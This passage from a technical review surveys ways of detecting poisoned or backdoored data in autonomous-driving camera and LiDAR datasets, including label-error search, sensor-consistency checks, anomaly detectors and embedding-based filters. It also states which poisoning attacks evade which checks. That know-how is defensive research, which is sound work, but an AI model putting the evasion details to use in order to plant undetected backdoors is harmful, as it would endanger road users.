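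Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* that confident learning assumes label errors don't depend on the image. This is a reasonable approximation for mistakes by tired annotators, but it is false for a backdoor because the labels are wrong exactly where the trigger appears.

Random folds make this worse. If 500 poisoned images are spread evenly over five folds, each model still trains on 400 of them. It may learn the backdoor from those 400 and then predict the attacker's label for the other 100, so that label and prediction agree. To avoid this, a team can make each contractor or delivery a separate fold, so that the model used to check a source has never trained on it, or use a detector that has never trained on the suspect dataset.

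Confident learning was designed for images with one label each, whereas a street scene has dozens of boxes. Schubert and colleagues' own method, loss inspection, works box by box. It uses a detector with two stages: the first proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies them and refines their position. For every box, the method adds up the losses of both stages, measured against the labels, and ranks the boxes by the total. Each kind of error raises a different part of the sum:

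- A missing box gives a high first-stage loss, because the detector is confident that there is an object where the labels show only background.
- A misplaced box gives a high position loss in both stages.
- A misclassified box leaves the first stage nearly unaffected and raises the classification loss in the second.
- A box around nothing gives a high classification loss in both. The method adds every existing label to the detector's proposals so that it can't overlook these.

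When 20% of the labels in BDD100K, a US driving dataset, were given artificial errors, the AUROC for finding them was 0.96 if the detector had trained on the original labels and 0.92 if it had trained on the corrupted ones. Real errors were harder to find. They made up 47.5% of the 200 highest-ranked boxes on KITTI and 15.5% on BDD100K. Most of the KITTI errors were boxes around objects that had disappeared behind something, such as a bus, and none was a missing box.

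That last result is worrying because missing boxes are the most common error. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate KITTI's training images, which raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. They used the differences between the old and new labels to test four ways of finding label errors. The simplest ranks the predicted boxes that match no label by the detector's confidence. ObjectLab scores the mismatch between predictions and labels, and MetaDetect trains a second model to judge whether each prediction is correct.

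| Method | KITTI: precision | KITTI: recall | Cityscapes: precision | Cityscapes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by confidence | 57% | 62% | 28% | 44% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 24% | 39% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% | 19% | 41% |

The simplest method performed best on both datasets. Loss inspection had to use a different detector from the others, so its row isn't strictly comparable. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold knowing the correct answers.

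It is uncertain how well this carries over to poisoning, since these errors were not malicious. Most of KITTI's missing boxes belong to small or ambiguous objects, or lie in areas that its annotators deliberately left unlabelled. Of 22,710 missing boxes, only 961 were for objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high agreement. An attacker who deletes the boxes of nearby cars leaves a more obvious gap, so recall could be higher. But a reviewer would still have to tell the attacker's deletions apart from those 961 missing boxes, which equal 2.4% of the number of original labels.

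A better ranking can't recover an object that the detector never proposed. An earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), reports 330 clearly visible people whose boxes were missing or badly placed. One detector found 186 of them and another found 260. With looser criteria that included people who appeared smaller, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. The reference detector's own mistakes also cause false alarms, according to *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025).

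Correcting the flagged labels can also introduce errors. In the cheapest procedure in the pedestrian study, eleven people answered a single question about each box, whether it showed a pedestrian. This introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. Splitting the question in two (is it a real human, and what is the person doing?) and asking more people about the doubtful cases gave better labels at about twice the cost.

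### Does the object make physical sense?

A labelled object should return LiDAR points, with fewer at greater distances. A scanner that takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically gets nearly 90 points from an adult half a metre wide and 1.7 m tall at 20 m, and about 10 at 60 m. An empty box at 20 m is therefore suspicious unless something was blocking the view, as with KITTI's boxes behind buses. If the box is nearly empty and a dense group of points lies just beside it, someone may have moved the box, as the attackers did in *BadFusion*.

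Boxes that nobody has tampered with can also miss the points they should contain. A rotating LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second per scan, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined 30 sequences from three datasets and found boxes up to 2.5 m out of place. They corrected the boxes by looking for a path that a real vehicle could follow, with a steady turn rate and acceleration, and that also fitted the points after allowing for motion during the scan. On average, the corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more points than the originals.

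A rule that flags every box more than half a metre out of place would flag a lot of clean motorway traffic. In the sequences from the public dataset Argoverse 2, three standard deviations of the error came to 1.36 m along the direction of travel but only 0.55 m across it, so a box that is a metre too far to the side deserves more suspicion than one that is a metre too far ahead.

Size is another check. In a pinhole camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears

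$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a 1.7 m adult at 20 m is 102 pixels tall. If the label is a 40-pixel box, either the person is 0.67 m tall or the distance is really 51 m. LiDAR can settle which, and if it confirms 20 m, the box is probably wrong. (It may also be an honest box around someone half hidden by a parked car.)

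Choosing which heights to accept is difficult. A rule that accepts people between 1.4 and 2.0 m tall allows boxes of 84 to 120 pixels at 20 m. A child of 1.0 m is 60 pixels tall and a wheelchair user with a seated height of 1.3 m is 78, so the rule flags both. If the team lowers the limit to 0.8 m, or 48 pixels, both pass, but so does an adult's box that an attacker has shrunk to half its height. A better rule compares each box with that person's height as measured by LiDAR. If the points on the child span about a metre, a 60-pixel box is right. This works at short range, where there are enough points to measure.

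Automatic labelling produces some implausible boxes even without an attacker, because LiDAR captures only the near side of an object. *AmodalBox* (2026) describes a system that estimates an object's full shape first. Initially, 0.72% of its boxes had more than 20 times the normal volume for their class, and adding a safeguard cut the share to 0.05%. Without the safeguard, a labeller like this could produce more implausible boxes than an attacker who poisons 0.5% of the data.

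### Agreement between sensors and over time

Checks can also compare one detector with another. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applied two rules to nuScenes. One flags disagreements between a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, such as when the camera detector misses a car. The other flags several overlapping boxes on what should be a single vehicle.

Writing such rules by hand is laborious, and it is hard to decide how serious each violation is. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a system, Fixy, that learns from existing labels which box volumes and speeds are common for each class. It then runs a LiDAR detector over a scene, links overlapping boxes from frame to frame into tracks, and removes every track that has a human label. It ranks the remaining tracks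 by how plausible their volumes and speeds are. An unlabeled track with the size and steady motion of a truck, for example, is probably a truck the annotators missed.

In one 15-second scene that the team had audited exhaustively, Fixy found 18 of 24 unlabelled objects, a recall of 75%. On a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, its precision among the ten highest-ranked tracks was 69%. A commercial vendor had labelled and vetted the Lyft data, but 32 of the 46 scenes contained errors. Fixy also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that an internal audit had missed.

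The method should suit attacks that delete the boxes of real cars, though Kang and colleagues didn't test it on poisoned data. They also searched for labelled objects that lose their box for a single frame, and found only one case in both datasets. Such gaps seem to be rare in clean labels, so dozens of them would be good evidence of tampering. However, an attacker can avoid leaving gaps by deleting an object's box in every frame. The method also ranks typical objects higher, so an unlabelled wheelchair user, whose box has an unusual volume for a pedestrian, would probably rank below an unlabelled adult on foot.

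### Near-duplicates

Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes, so it can find an image that someone has copied and slightly changed. Engineers commonly treat two images as near-duplicates if their codes differ in 10 or fewer bits.

In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, a study with Volvo Cars, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) compared image hashes to look for overlap between training and test data. They split Volvo's Cirrus dataset by driving sequence and found very few similar pairs across the training and test sets. The closest pair differed by 4 bits. They then deliberately copied test images into the training set. With a tenth of the test images copied, the detector's mean average precision rose from 0.49 to 0.60, although it had become no better at driving scenes it hadn't seen. They also found previously unknown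 overlap in KITTI. If the training data is poisoned, such overlap means that the test set may contain the same tampered scenes.

The most useful sign is a pair of near-identical images with different labels. If an attacker takes a public photograph, adds a small yellow square and deletes the pedestrian's box, the perceptual hash barely changes, so the search will match the copy to the original and reveal the missing box. Near-duplicates alone are weak evidence of poisoning because consecutive frames look alike and test cars drive the same routes repeatedly, as *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* points out. The search fails if the attacker puts the square into hundreds of unrelated scenes, because the hash describes the whole image and a small patch barely changes it.

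### Which attacks get through

The table is inferred from how the checks and the attacks work. The studies of label errors and sensor agreement described here measured accidental errors, not deliberate poisoning.

| Check | Can catch | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Any change after signing; split-view poisoning | Poison already present at signing; frontrunning; objects placed at the roadside |
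| Label-error search | Missing, moved or misclassified boxes, as in BadDet and the basic roof-object attack | Clean-label poisons; backdoors that the checking model has learned too |
| Box against LiDAR points and size | Shrunken or displaced boxes, as in *BadFusion* and *MOBA* | Deleted boxes, since there is nothing to measure |
| Camera against LiDAR | Edits to one sensor's file, such as fake vehicles or added points | Real objects that both sensors record |
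| Movement between frames | Boxes that vanish or jump in single frames | Boxes deleted along a whole track |
| Near-duplicate search | Altered copies of images in the archive | New scenes that share a small trigger |

The label checks look for a conflict between the label and the scene, so they miss clean-label poisons, whose labels match the scene. In Parsons and Li's attack, a detector finds the altered car, the box fits, the loss is low and an out-of-fold model predicts the same label. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, marks a series of other published methods as clean-label.

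## Finding unusual images and scans without training on the suspect data

To find clean-label poisons, a defender has to examine the image or scan itself, which anomaly detectors do without using the label. The image detectors described here use a neural network trained on other data, usually public photographs, so poison in the suspect dataset can't have planted a backdoor in the network, though it could already contain one. Most of these methods come from factory inspection, where software looks for scratches in photographs of nearly identical products, and road scenes vary far more than those photographs do.

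### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers train it on normal images, so it should rebuild common things well and unfamiliar things badly. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values and a reconstruction $\hat x$, the simplest anomaly score is the average squared error:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat x_i)^2$$

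Averaging an autoencoder's reconstruction error over the whole frame hides small objects, as Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, a study of driving video. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels covers 0.6% of a 320-by-320 image. Even if the error in that patch is ten times the error elsewhere, the average rises by only about 5%. A better score is the highest error among small windows of the image.

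Autoencoders have another weakness, which Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020) mention in *PaDiM*: they sometimes rebuild anomalous images well too.

### Distance from normal embeddings

Other detectors compare embeddings instead of pixels. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding $z$, and the image's anomaly score is the average distance from $z$ to the $k$ nearest embeddings in a trusted reference set. An image of a crossing at dusk gets a low score if the reference set contains similar images.

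The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual neighbours with a summary of the whole reference set, namely its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

*Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) explains that dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal data hardly varies. Suppose an embedding had two unrelated numbers, brightness with a standard deviation of 10 and road texture with a standard deviation of 1. An image 5 units from the mean would have a distance of 0.5 if it differed only in brightness, but 5 if it differed only in texture.

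Driving data forms many clusters (motorways, tunnels, snow), so a single mean represents it poorly. The average of a day image and a night image, for example, may resemble no real frame. More flexible density models can help. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) combined them with embeddings from large pretrained vision models, and the combination identified unfamiliar driving images better than existing methods.

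A whole-image embedding may also change very little when someone adds a small patch. PaDiM therefore divides the image into a grid and fits a separate mean and covariance at each position, so that it compares sky with sky and road with road. The image's score is the largest Mahalanobis distance on the grid. The method works best when every image has the same layout. It also needs many reference images, because the embedding at each position can have 448 numbers. Defard and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix to make it invertible.

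PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, drops the fixed positions. It stores the embeddings of normal patches in a memory bank $B$ and compares every patch $p$ of a new image with all of them:

$$s^{*}(x) = \max_{p \in P(x)}\ \min_{b \in B}\ \lVert p - b \rVert$$

$P(x)$ is the set of patches in the image, so the score is the largest distance between any patch and its closest match in the bank. The bank grows quickly. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes an implementation in which each image has 784 patches, and 200 to 300 images produce about 200,000 entries. PatchCore shrinks the bank by repeatedly keeping the patch that differs most from those already kept, which preserves variety better than random selection.

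The last step in PatchCore affects rare road users because it discounts the anomaly score less when the closest match in the bank is itself isolated. A wheelchair whose only match is the one other wheelchair in the reference set therefore ranks as more anomalous than a car at the same distance from its closest match.

### The threshold and the trusted reference set

For any of these image detectors, an engineer can score a trusted reference set and put the threshold at a high percentile of the results. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of clean images will score above it, provided that the reference set resembles the rest of the data. (The images used for this should not also be in the memory bank, where each would match itself perfectly.)

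The number of clean images limits how strict the threshold can be. A team with 99 clean images can't check whether a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, because at that rate the detector would raise only about 0.1 false alarms on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms.

The verified images used for comparison also need to cover the variety in the data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) compared suspect images with a handful of verified ones in *SAGE*, using a network trained on a different dataset. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their detector removed about 200 clean images when the verified images were spread evenly over the classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. For driving data, the verified images would have to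 be spread evenly over light, weather and road users. If they showed only sunny motorways, the detector would treat snowy streets as suspicious.

Unlike the other methods here, *SAGE* also includes verified poisons in its reference set, two in the standard setup. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) and *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) go further and train classifiers to separate poisoned images from clean ones. This requires a team to already have examples of the attack.

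A contaminated reference set can ruin a detector. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put one poisoned image among the 100 clean references of a detector that analyses image frequencies. The share of poisons it caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11%. A memory bank has the same problem, since one stored trigger gives every other copy of the trigger a close match. PatchCore may even be more likely to keep the trigger, because it shrinks the bank by keeping whatever looks least like the rest. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites older work in which poisoning also shifted a detector's model of what is normal.

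Inspecting the reference images by eye isn't enough to show that they are clean. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators inspect images poisoned by 16 attacks. The annotators caught about 92% of the images with flipped labels but missed over 86% of those in which only the image had changed. A carmaker would do better to build its reference set from recordings whose whole history it controls.

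### A comparison on poisoned images

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested whether factory anomaly-detection methods can find poisoned images. In *AutoDetect*, they ran several of these methods and a simpler detector of their own on images carrying a BadDet-style patch.

Their detector, also called AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The autoencoder reconstructs a 320-by-320-pixel image. AutoDetect then slides a 25-by-25-pixel window over the reconstruction errors, one pixel at a time, and records the mean error in each window, called the slice error. It fits a normal distribution to the slice errors from clean reference images and flags a new image if its largest slice error is above a chosen percentile of that distribution. Liezenga and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile or higher.

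The 95th percentile is calculated over individual slices, but each image contains 87,616 overlapping slices and one high error is enough to flag it, so this doesn't guarantee a 5% false positive rate for images. It would be safer to calculate the percentile from the largest slice error in each reference image.

For the test, the researchers took clean images from three datasets and added a copy of each with a colourful, slightly transparent patch, 25 pixels wide, at a random position. The datasets were COCO, VOC2007, which also contains everyday photographs, and MilCivVeh, the researchers' own collection of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. The table gives the AUROC.

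| Detector | COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD, a method for locating patches | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |
| PatchCore, CFA and EfficientAD | about 0.5 | not run | not run |

CFA is a variant of PatchCore, and EfficientAD compares the outputs of several networks. None of the three methods did better than chance on COCO. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that PatchCore's memory bank can't hold enough patches to represent such varied scenes, and that the distance to the nearest stored patch is therefore a poor measure of how unusual an image is.

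The comparison wasn't entirely even. PatchCore needed more than 100 GB of memory, so the researchers built its bank from 5% of COCO's training images, and they gave PaDiM 10%. A larger bank might have helped, but the variety of the scenes is probably the main reason for the poor results, because PaDiM did even worse on the small military dataset, where memory should not have been an obstacle.

AutoDetect works much less well on small patches. With the 25-pixel window, its AUROC on COCO was 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide, 0.53 at 15 pixels and 0.50 at 10. A window of 10 pixels raised the last figure only to 0.63. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches could poison a model at all. Their own attack results don't settle this. With 30% of the training images poisoned, the highest success rate against one of their two object detectors, 39%, came from the 10-pixel patch. (The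 poisoned models also misclassified many clean images, so the false labels may have done more of the damage than the patch.)

A trigger on a pedestrian would often be even smaller. With the focal length of 1,200 pixels used in the previous section, a 20 cm square on a jacket 20 m away is 12 pixels wide. Shrinking the frame from 1,920 pixels across to 320 reduces that to 2 pixels. A team could instead cut the frame into tiles at full resolution, but 12 pixels is still in the range where AutoDetect did poorly, and each extra tile adds another chance of a false alarm.

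The study shows that slice errors can reveal a visible, digitally inserted patch of about the right size. The researchers didn't test a driving dataset or physical patches, and they didn't retrain a model on the filtered data to check whether the backdoor was gone. They doubt that AutoDetect would find poisons that don't use patches. Half of the test images were poisoned, which doesn't distort the AUROC but makes the detector look far more practical than it would be on an archive where poison is rare.

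### Road scenes and LiDAR scans

The factory methods did much better in a test on simulated roads. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight anomaly detectors on 1,850 camera frames from ten road scenes made with CARLA. Nearly 15% of the frames contained an object that didn't belong on the road. The detectors learned only from normal frames, and each was paired with up to four pretrained networks. PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.99 with every network and PaDiM had between 0.96 and 0.99, but the weakest method ranged from 0.45 to 0.69.

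This is compatible with the TNO result, because frames from ten simulated scenes resemble one another far more than COCO's photographs do, so a memory bank can cover them. Real archives from many countries and seasons are probably more varied than the simulated frames but less varied than COCO. The anomalies were also obstacles in the road rather than triggers on a jacket, and the detectors tended to miss small or distant ones.

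Another problem with PatchCore was that it picked out the right frames but not the right places in them, so a reviewer would know that a frame is odd but not what to look at. Its average precision for individual pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.09, against 0.68 for the best method. Genilotti and colleagues blame the memory bank, which doesn't record where in the image a patch came from.

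LiDAR methods usually give each point its own anomaly score. A network trained on known classes, such as road, car and person, is less confident about points on an object that fits none of them, so low confidence can serve as the score. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) provides real scans for testing such methods. These scans contain stray objects rather than poison, including buckets, chairs and surfboards, according to *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Most of the objects return very few points, and the benchmark counts only those with more than five. A cluster of 1,000 points like the one in Parsons and Li's attack should be easier to detect, but a detector of unfamiliar objects might still classify it as part of the car it is attached to.

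### Driving logs and the scenes developers want

Logs of speed, braking and surrounding traffic are tables of numbers, which suit an isolation forest. The program picks a random signal and a random cut-off, splits the records in two, and repeats this until each record stands alone. Unusual records need fewer splits. After building many such trees, the program computes

$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(m)},$$

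where $h(x)$ is the number of splits that isolate record $x$ in one tree, $E$ is the average over all trees, and $c(m)$ adjusts for the number of records $m$ in each tree. With 256 records per tree, $c$ is about 10.2. A record that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, applied this to 100 hours of test drives on European roads. They cut the recordings into overlapping six-second windows and described each by features such as rain, road surface, lane keeping, time to collision and relative change in speed. (Braking from 30 to 10 km/h counts as 0.67, and from 200 to 180 km/h as 0.1.) They set the expected share of anomalies by hand, and this determined the threshold. They had no trusted reference set and built the trees from the unlabelled data. A team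 with trusted logs could build the trees from those, so that poisoned data doesn't affect what counts as normal.

Of the 100 windows with the highest scores, 65 matched hand-written rules for rare or hazardous events. With a variant that first transforms the features using random, untrained neural networks, 84 matched. Of 100 windows chosen at random, 12 matched. The test was fairly easy because the rules used the same features as the forest. The random result is also odd, because the rules covered about 2% of the data, so a random 100 should contain about two matches.

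An isolation forest may be a poor defence against the log poisoning that Chen and colleagues demonstrated. It relies on anomalies being few and different, but their attack adds many near-copies of the same double overtaking, and similar records take more splits to isolate.

Le and colleagues were looking for scenes that developers need, such as fast driving on a slippery road or hard braking after another car changed lanes without signalling, rather than for poison. Ji and colleagues argue that the safety of a self-driving car depends largely on how it handles rare situations. Their example is the 2023 San Francisco accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her. A recording of such an accident should rank near the top of any anomaly ranking. If a team deletes the highest-scoring samples to remove poison, it also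 deletes these recordings. A later section covers which road users this affects most.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose an archive has 1,000,000 frames, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It finds 900 poisoned frames and flags 49,950 clean ones, so its precision is 1.8%. In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and poisoning rate $\pi$,

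$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| False positive rate | Poisoned frames flagged | Clean frames flagged | Precision | Review at 30 seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 424 hours |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 91 hours |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 16 hours |

The first row is realistic. AutoDetect was 95% accurate on VOC2007, and on a test set that is half poisoned, its miss rate and false positive rate therefore add up to 10%. *SAGE* had a much lower false positive rate, between about 0.5% and 1% in its main CIFAR-10 tests, but only 1% of the images were poisoned, so 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. For that reason, the false positive rate at a fixed recall is more useful to a team than the AUROC. *DriveOSS* (2026), a LiDAR benchmark, reports this rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the unfamiliar points.

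Human review may not fix low precision. The annotators in the study by Zeng and colleagues wrongly flagged 9% of clean images and caught at most 14% of the poisoned images that had correct labels. At those rates, reviewers of the 50,850 flagged frames would correctly confirm about 126 as poisoned and wrongly confirm 4,560 clean ones. This would take more than 400 hours and raise precision from 1.8% to 2.7%. Zeng's annotators judged tiny photographs one at a time, so people looking at full-size road images may do better, but probably not by enough to make the first row workable.

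Reviewers are more likely to spot poisoned frames if they see flagged frames in groups. A program can sort the highest-scoring patches by similarity, so that hundreds of yellow squares appear side by side while most false alarms are scattered. Snow and wheelchairs will also form groups, but a reviewer can recognise those and keep them. A small sample may be enough to find out whether there is an attack. Even if only 1.8% of flagged frames are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has a 97% chance of including at least one, although a reviewer still has to recognise it.

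A team can also require a frame to fail a second test before sending it to review. Suppose a label check flags 90% of the poisoned frames and 2% of the clean ones. If its errors were independent of the anomaly detector's, 810 poisoned and 999 clean frames would fail both tests, and precision would rise from 1.8% to 45%. The label check doesn't help against clean-label poisons, and in practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a person in an unusual pose can easily cause both programs to make mistakes.

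## Finding poisoned samples with a model trained on the suspect data

A detector of unfamiliar images may miss a trigger as ordinary as a traffic cone, but in a poisoned dataset the cone has an unusual effect on training. A team can look for this effect by training a trial model on the suspect data and studying how the model represents each sample or how quickly it learns each one. This works only if the trial model learns the backdoor. Most tests have used image classifiers, which give each image a single label, so the methods need some adapting for driving data.

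### Activation clustering

Suppose an attacker adds a yellow square to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained model gives the real speed-limit signs and the altered stop signs the same answer, but for different reasons, and the difference should show in their embeddings. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure:

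1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Record every sample's embedding from the last hidden layer and group the embeddings by class.
3. Compress each embedding to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster contains poison.

The last step is the difficult one, because k-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean. A team can compare the clusters' sizes, assuming that poisoned samples are a minority, or calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. It can also retrain the model without one cluster and use the new model to classify the excluded images. If the new model classifies most of them as stop signs although they are labeled "speed limit", they are probably poisoned.

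Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried this on LISA, a set of traffic signs cropped from video taken from a moving car. With 15% or 33% of one class poisoned, clustering separated the poisoned data from the clean data perfectly. Retraining was the most reliable way to tell which cluster was poisoned. The silhouette score for warning signs was 0.09 both with and without poison, so it could not show whether that class was poisoned. Cluster size could also mislead, since one clean class of handwritten digits split 30 to 70, close to the 29 to 71 split of the poisoned warning signs.

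This was an easy test. The researchers couldn't plant the backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the class, but later attacks need far fewer samples and so leave a much smaller cluster to find.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score samples one by one instead of splitting each class in two. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the embeddings of one class and $\bar z$ their mean. The method subtracts $\bar z$ from every embedding, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix and computes the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which the class varies most. Each sample's score is its squared projection on that direction:

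$$\tau_i = \big((z_i - \bar z)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The team has to guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned samples in a class. It then removes one and a half times that many samples, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model.

A ten-point example shows how this works and how it fails. The dataset has eight clean points, four at $(0,1)$ and four at $(0,-1)$, and two poisons at $(5,0)$. The mean is $(1,0)$, so after centring, the clean points lie at $(-1,\pm 1)$ and the poisons at $(4,0)$. The squared coordinates add up to 40 horizontally and 8 vertically, so $v$ is horizontal. Clean points score 1 and poisons score 16, so the method removes the poisons.

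If the poisons are moved to $(0.5,0)$, the mean is $(0.1,0)$, and the sums are 0.4 horizontally and still 8 vertically. The top direction is now vertical, so clean points score 1, poisons score 0, and the filter removes only clean data. This happens when the poisons are less than about 2.2 units from the centre of the clean points, because the natural variation within the class is then larger than the variation the poison adds.

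Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where the $\mu$ are the groups' means, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. The rarer the poison, the further away it has to lie. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first example the squared distance is 25 and the formula asks for 30, yet the method still finds both poisons.

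In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them, and the attack stopped working after retraining. The filter could detect even single-pixel triggers, far smaller than the patches that AutoDetect could find, because training had amplified the signal. The same filter applied to the raw pixels found nothing useful.

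The filter fails against attacks that leave less separation between poisoned and clean samples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it with 100 poisoned images among 800. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images, even though it was given the poisoned class.

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) first tries to remove the natural variation. It estimates the covariance of the clean embeddings with robust statistics, which a minority of outliers can't shift very far. It then rescales the embeddings so that clean data varies equally in every direction, and whatever still stands out is more likely to be poison. This should help in the second example, where the clean points don't vary horizontally, so even a horizontal difference of half a unit is unusual.

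SPECTRE's results depend heavily on the dataset. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran SPECTRE against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and it found at least 78% of the poisons each time. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it found at least 98% in four attacks, 39% in one and none in the other four. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also reports good results on one dataset and poor ones on others.

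### Neighbours, influence and loss

Nearest-neighbour filtering compares each sample's label with the labels of the $k$ samples whose embeddings are closest, and removes the sample if most of them differ. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes it as a defence against clean-label attacks that work by feature collision. For example, an image of an empty road, correctly labelled "no pedestrian", might have an embedding that lies among those of pedestrians, so all its neighbours have a different label. The filter works only if poisons are a minority among their nearest neighbours. If 50 poisons with the same label lie close together and $k$ is 20, the filter keeps them because their nearest neighbours are mostly other poisons.

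Influence scores estimate how the model's error on one test sample would change if a given training sample counted for more. Koh and Liang, who brought the technique to neural networks in 2017, calculate

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla$ its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A high positive score means that the training sample $z$ makes the model worse on $z_{\text{test}}$. $H$ has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so in practice the calculation relies on approximations.

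Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary test samples. A team that doesn't know the trigger has no $z_{\text{test}}$ to start from, unless it gets one from an accident, such as a deployed car failing to detect somebody with a yellow square on their jacket. Influence scores suit subpopulation attacks better. If the model does badly on a test set of wheelchair users, a team can rank the training samples by how much they contribute to those errors, although honest labelling mistakes would rank high too.

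Loss during training is a signal that takes less computation to obtain. A simple trigger is easier to learn than the many appearances of a pedestrian, so the loss on poisoned samples may fall sooner. Anti-Backdoor Learning, published in 2021, isolates the samples with the lowest loss early in training and later trains the model to unlearn them, as Abbasi and colleagues explain. (Loss inspection, which is used to find label errors, selects the samples with the highest loss instead.) In a driving archive, however, frames of an empty motorway would probably also have a low loss early on.

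### Forcing the poisons apart

In all these methods, the team trains a model as usual and hopes that clean and poisoned samples will differ. Qi and colleagues argue that the defender should train the model in a way that makes them differ, since a trial model doesn't have to be good at its task.

Their method, confusion training, needs a trusted reference set. The team first trains a model normally on the suspect data. It then continues training on two kinds of batches at once, one from the suspect data with the labels as delivered, and one from the trusted set with random wrong labels. The combined loss is

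$$\frac{\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell\big(f(x'), y^{*}\big)}{\lambda},$$

where $x$ is a suspect image with label $y$, $x'$ a trusted image, $y^{*}$ its random wrong label, and $\lambda$ a number greater than 2, so that the wrong labels carry more weight. The program draws new wrong labels at every step, otherwise the model would memorise them.

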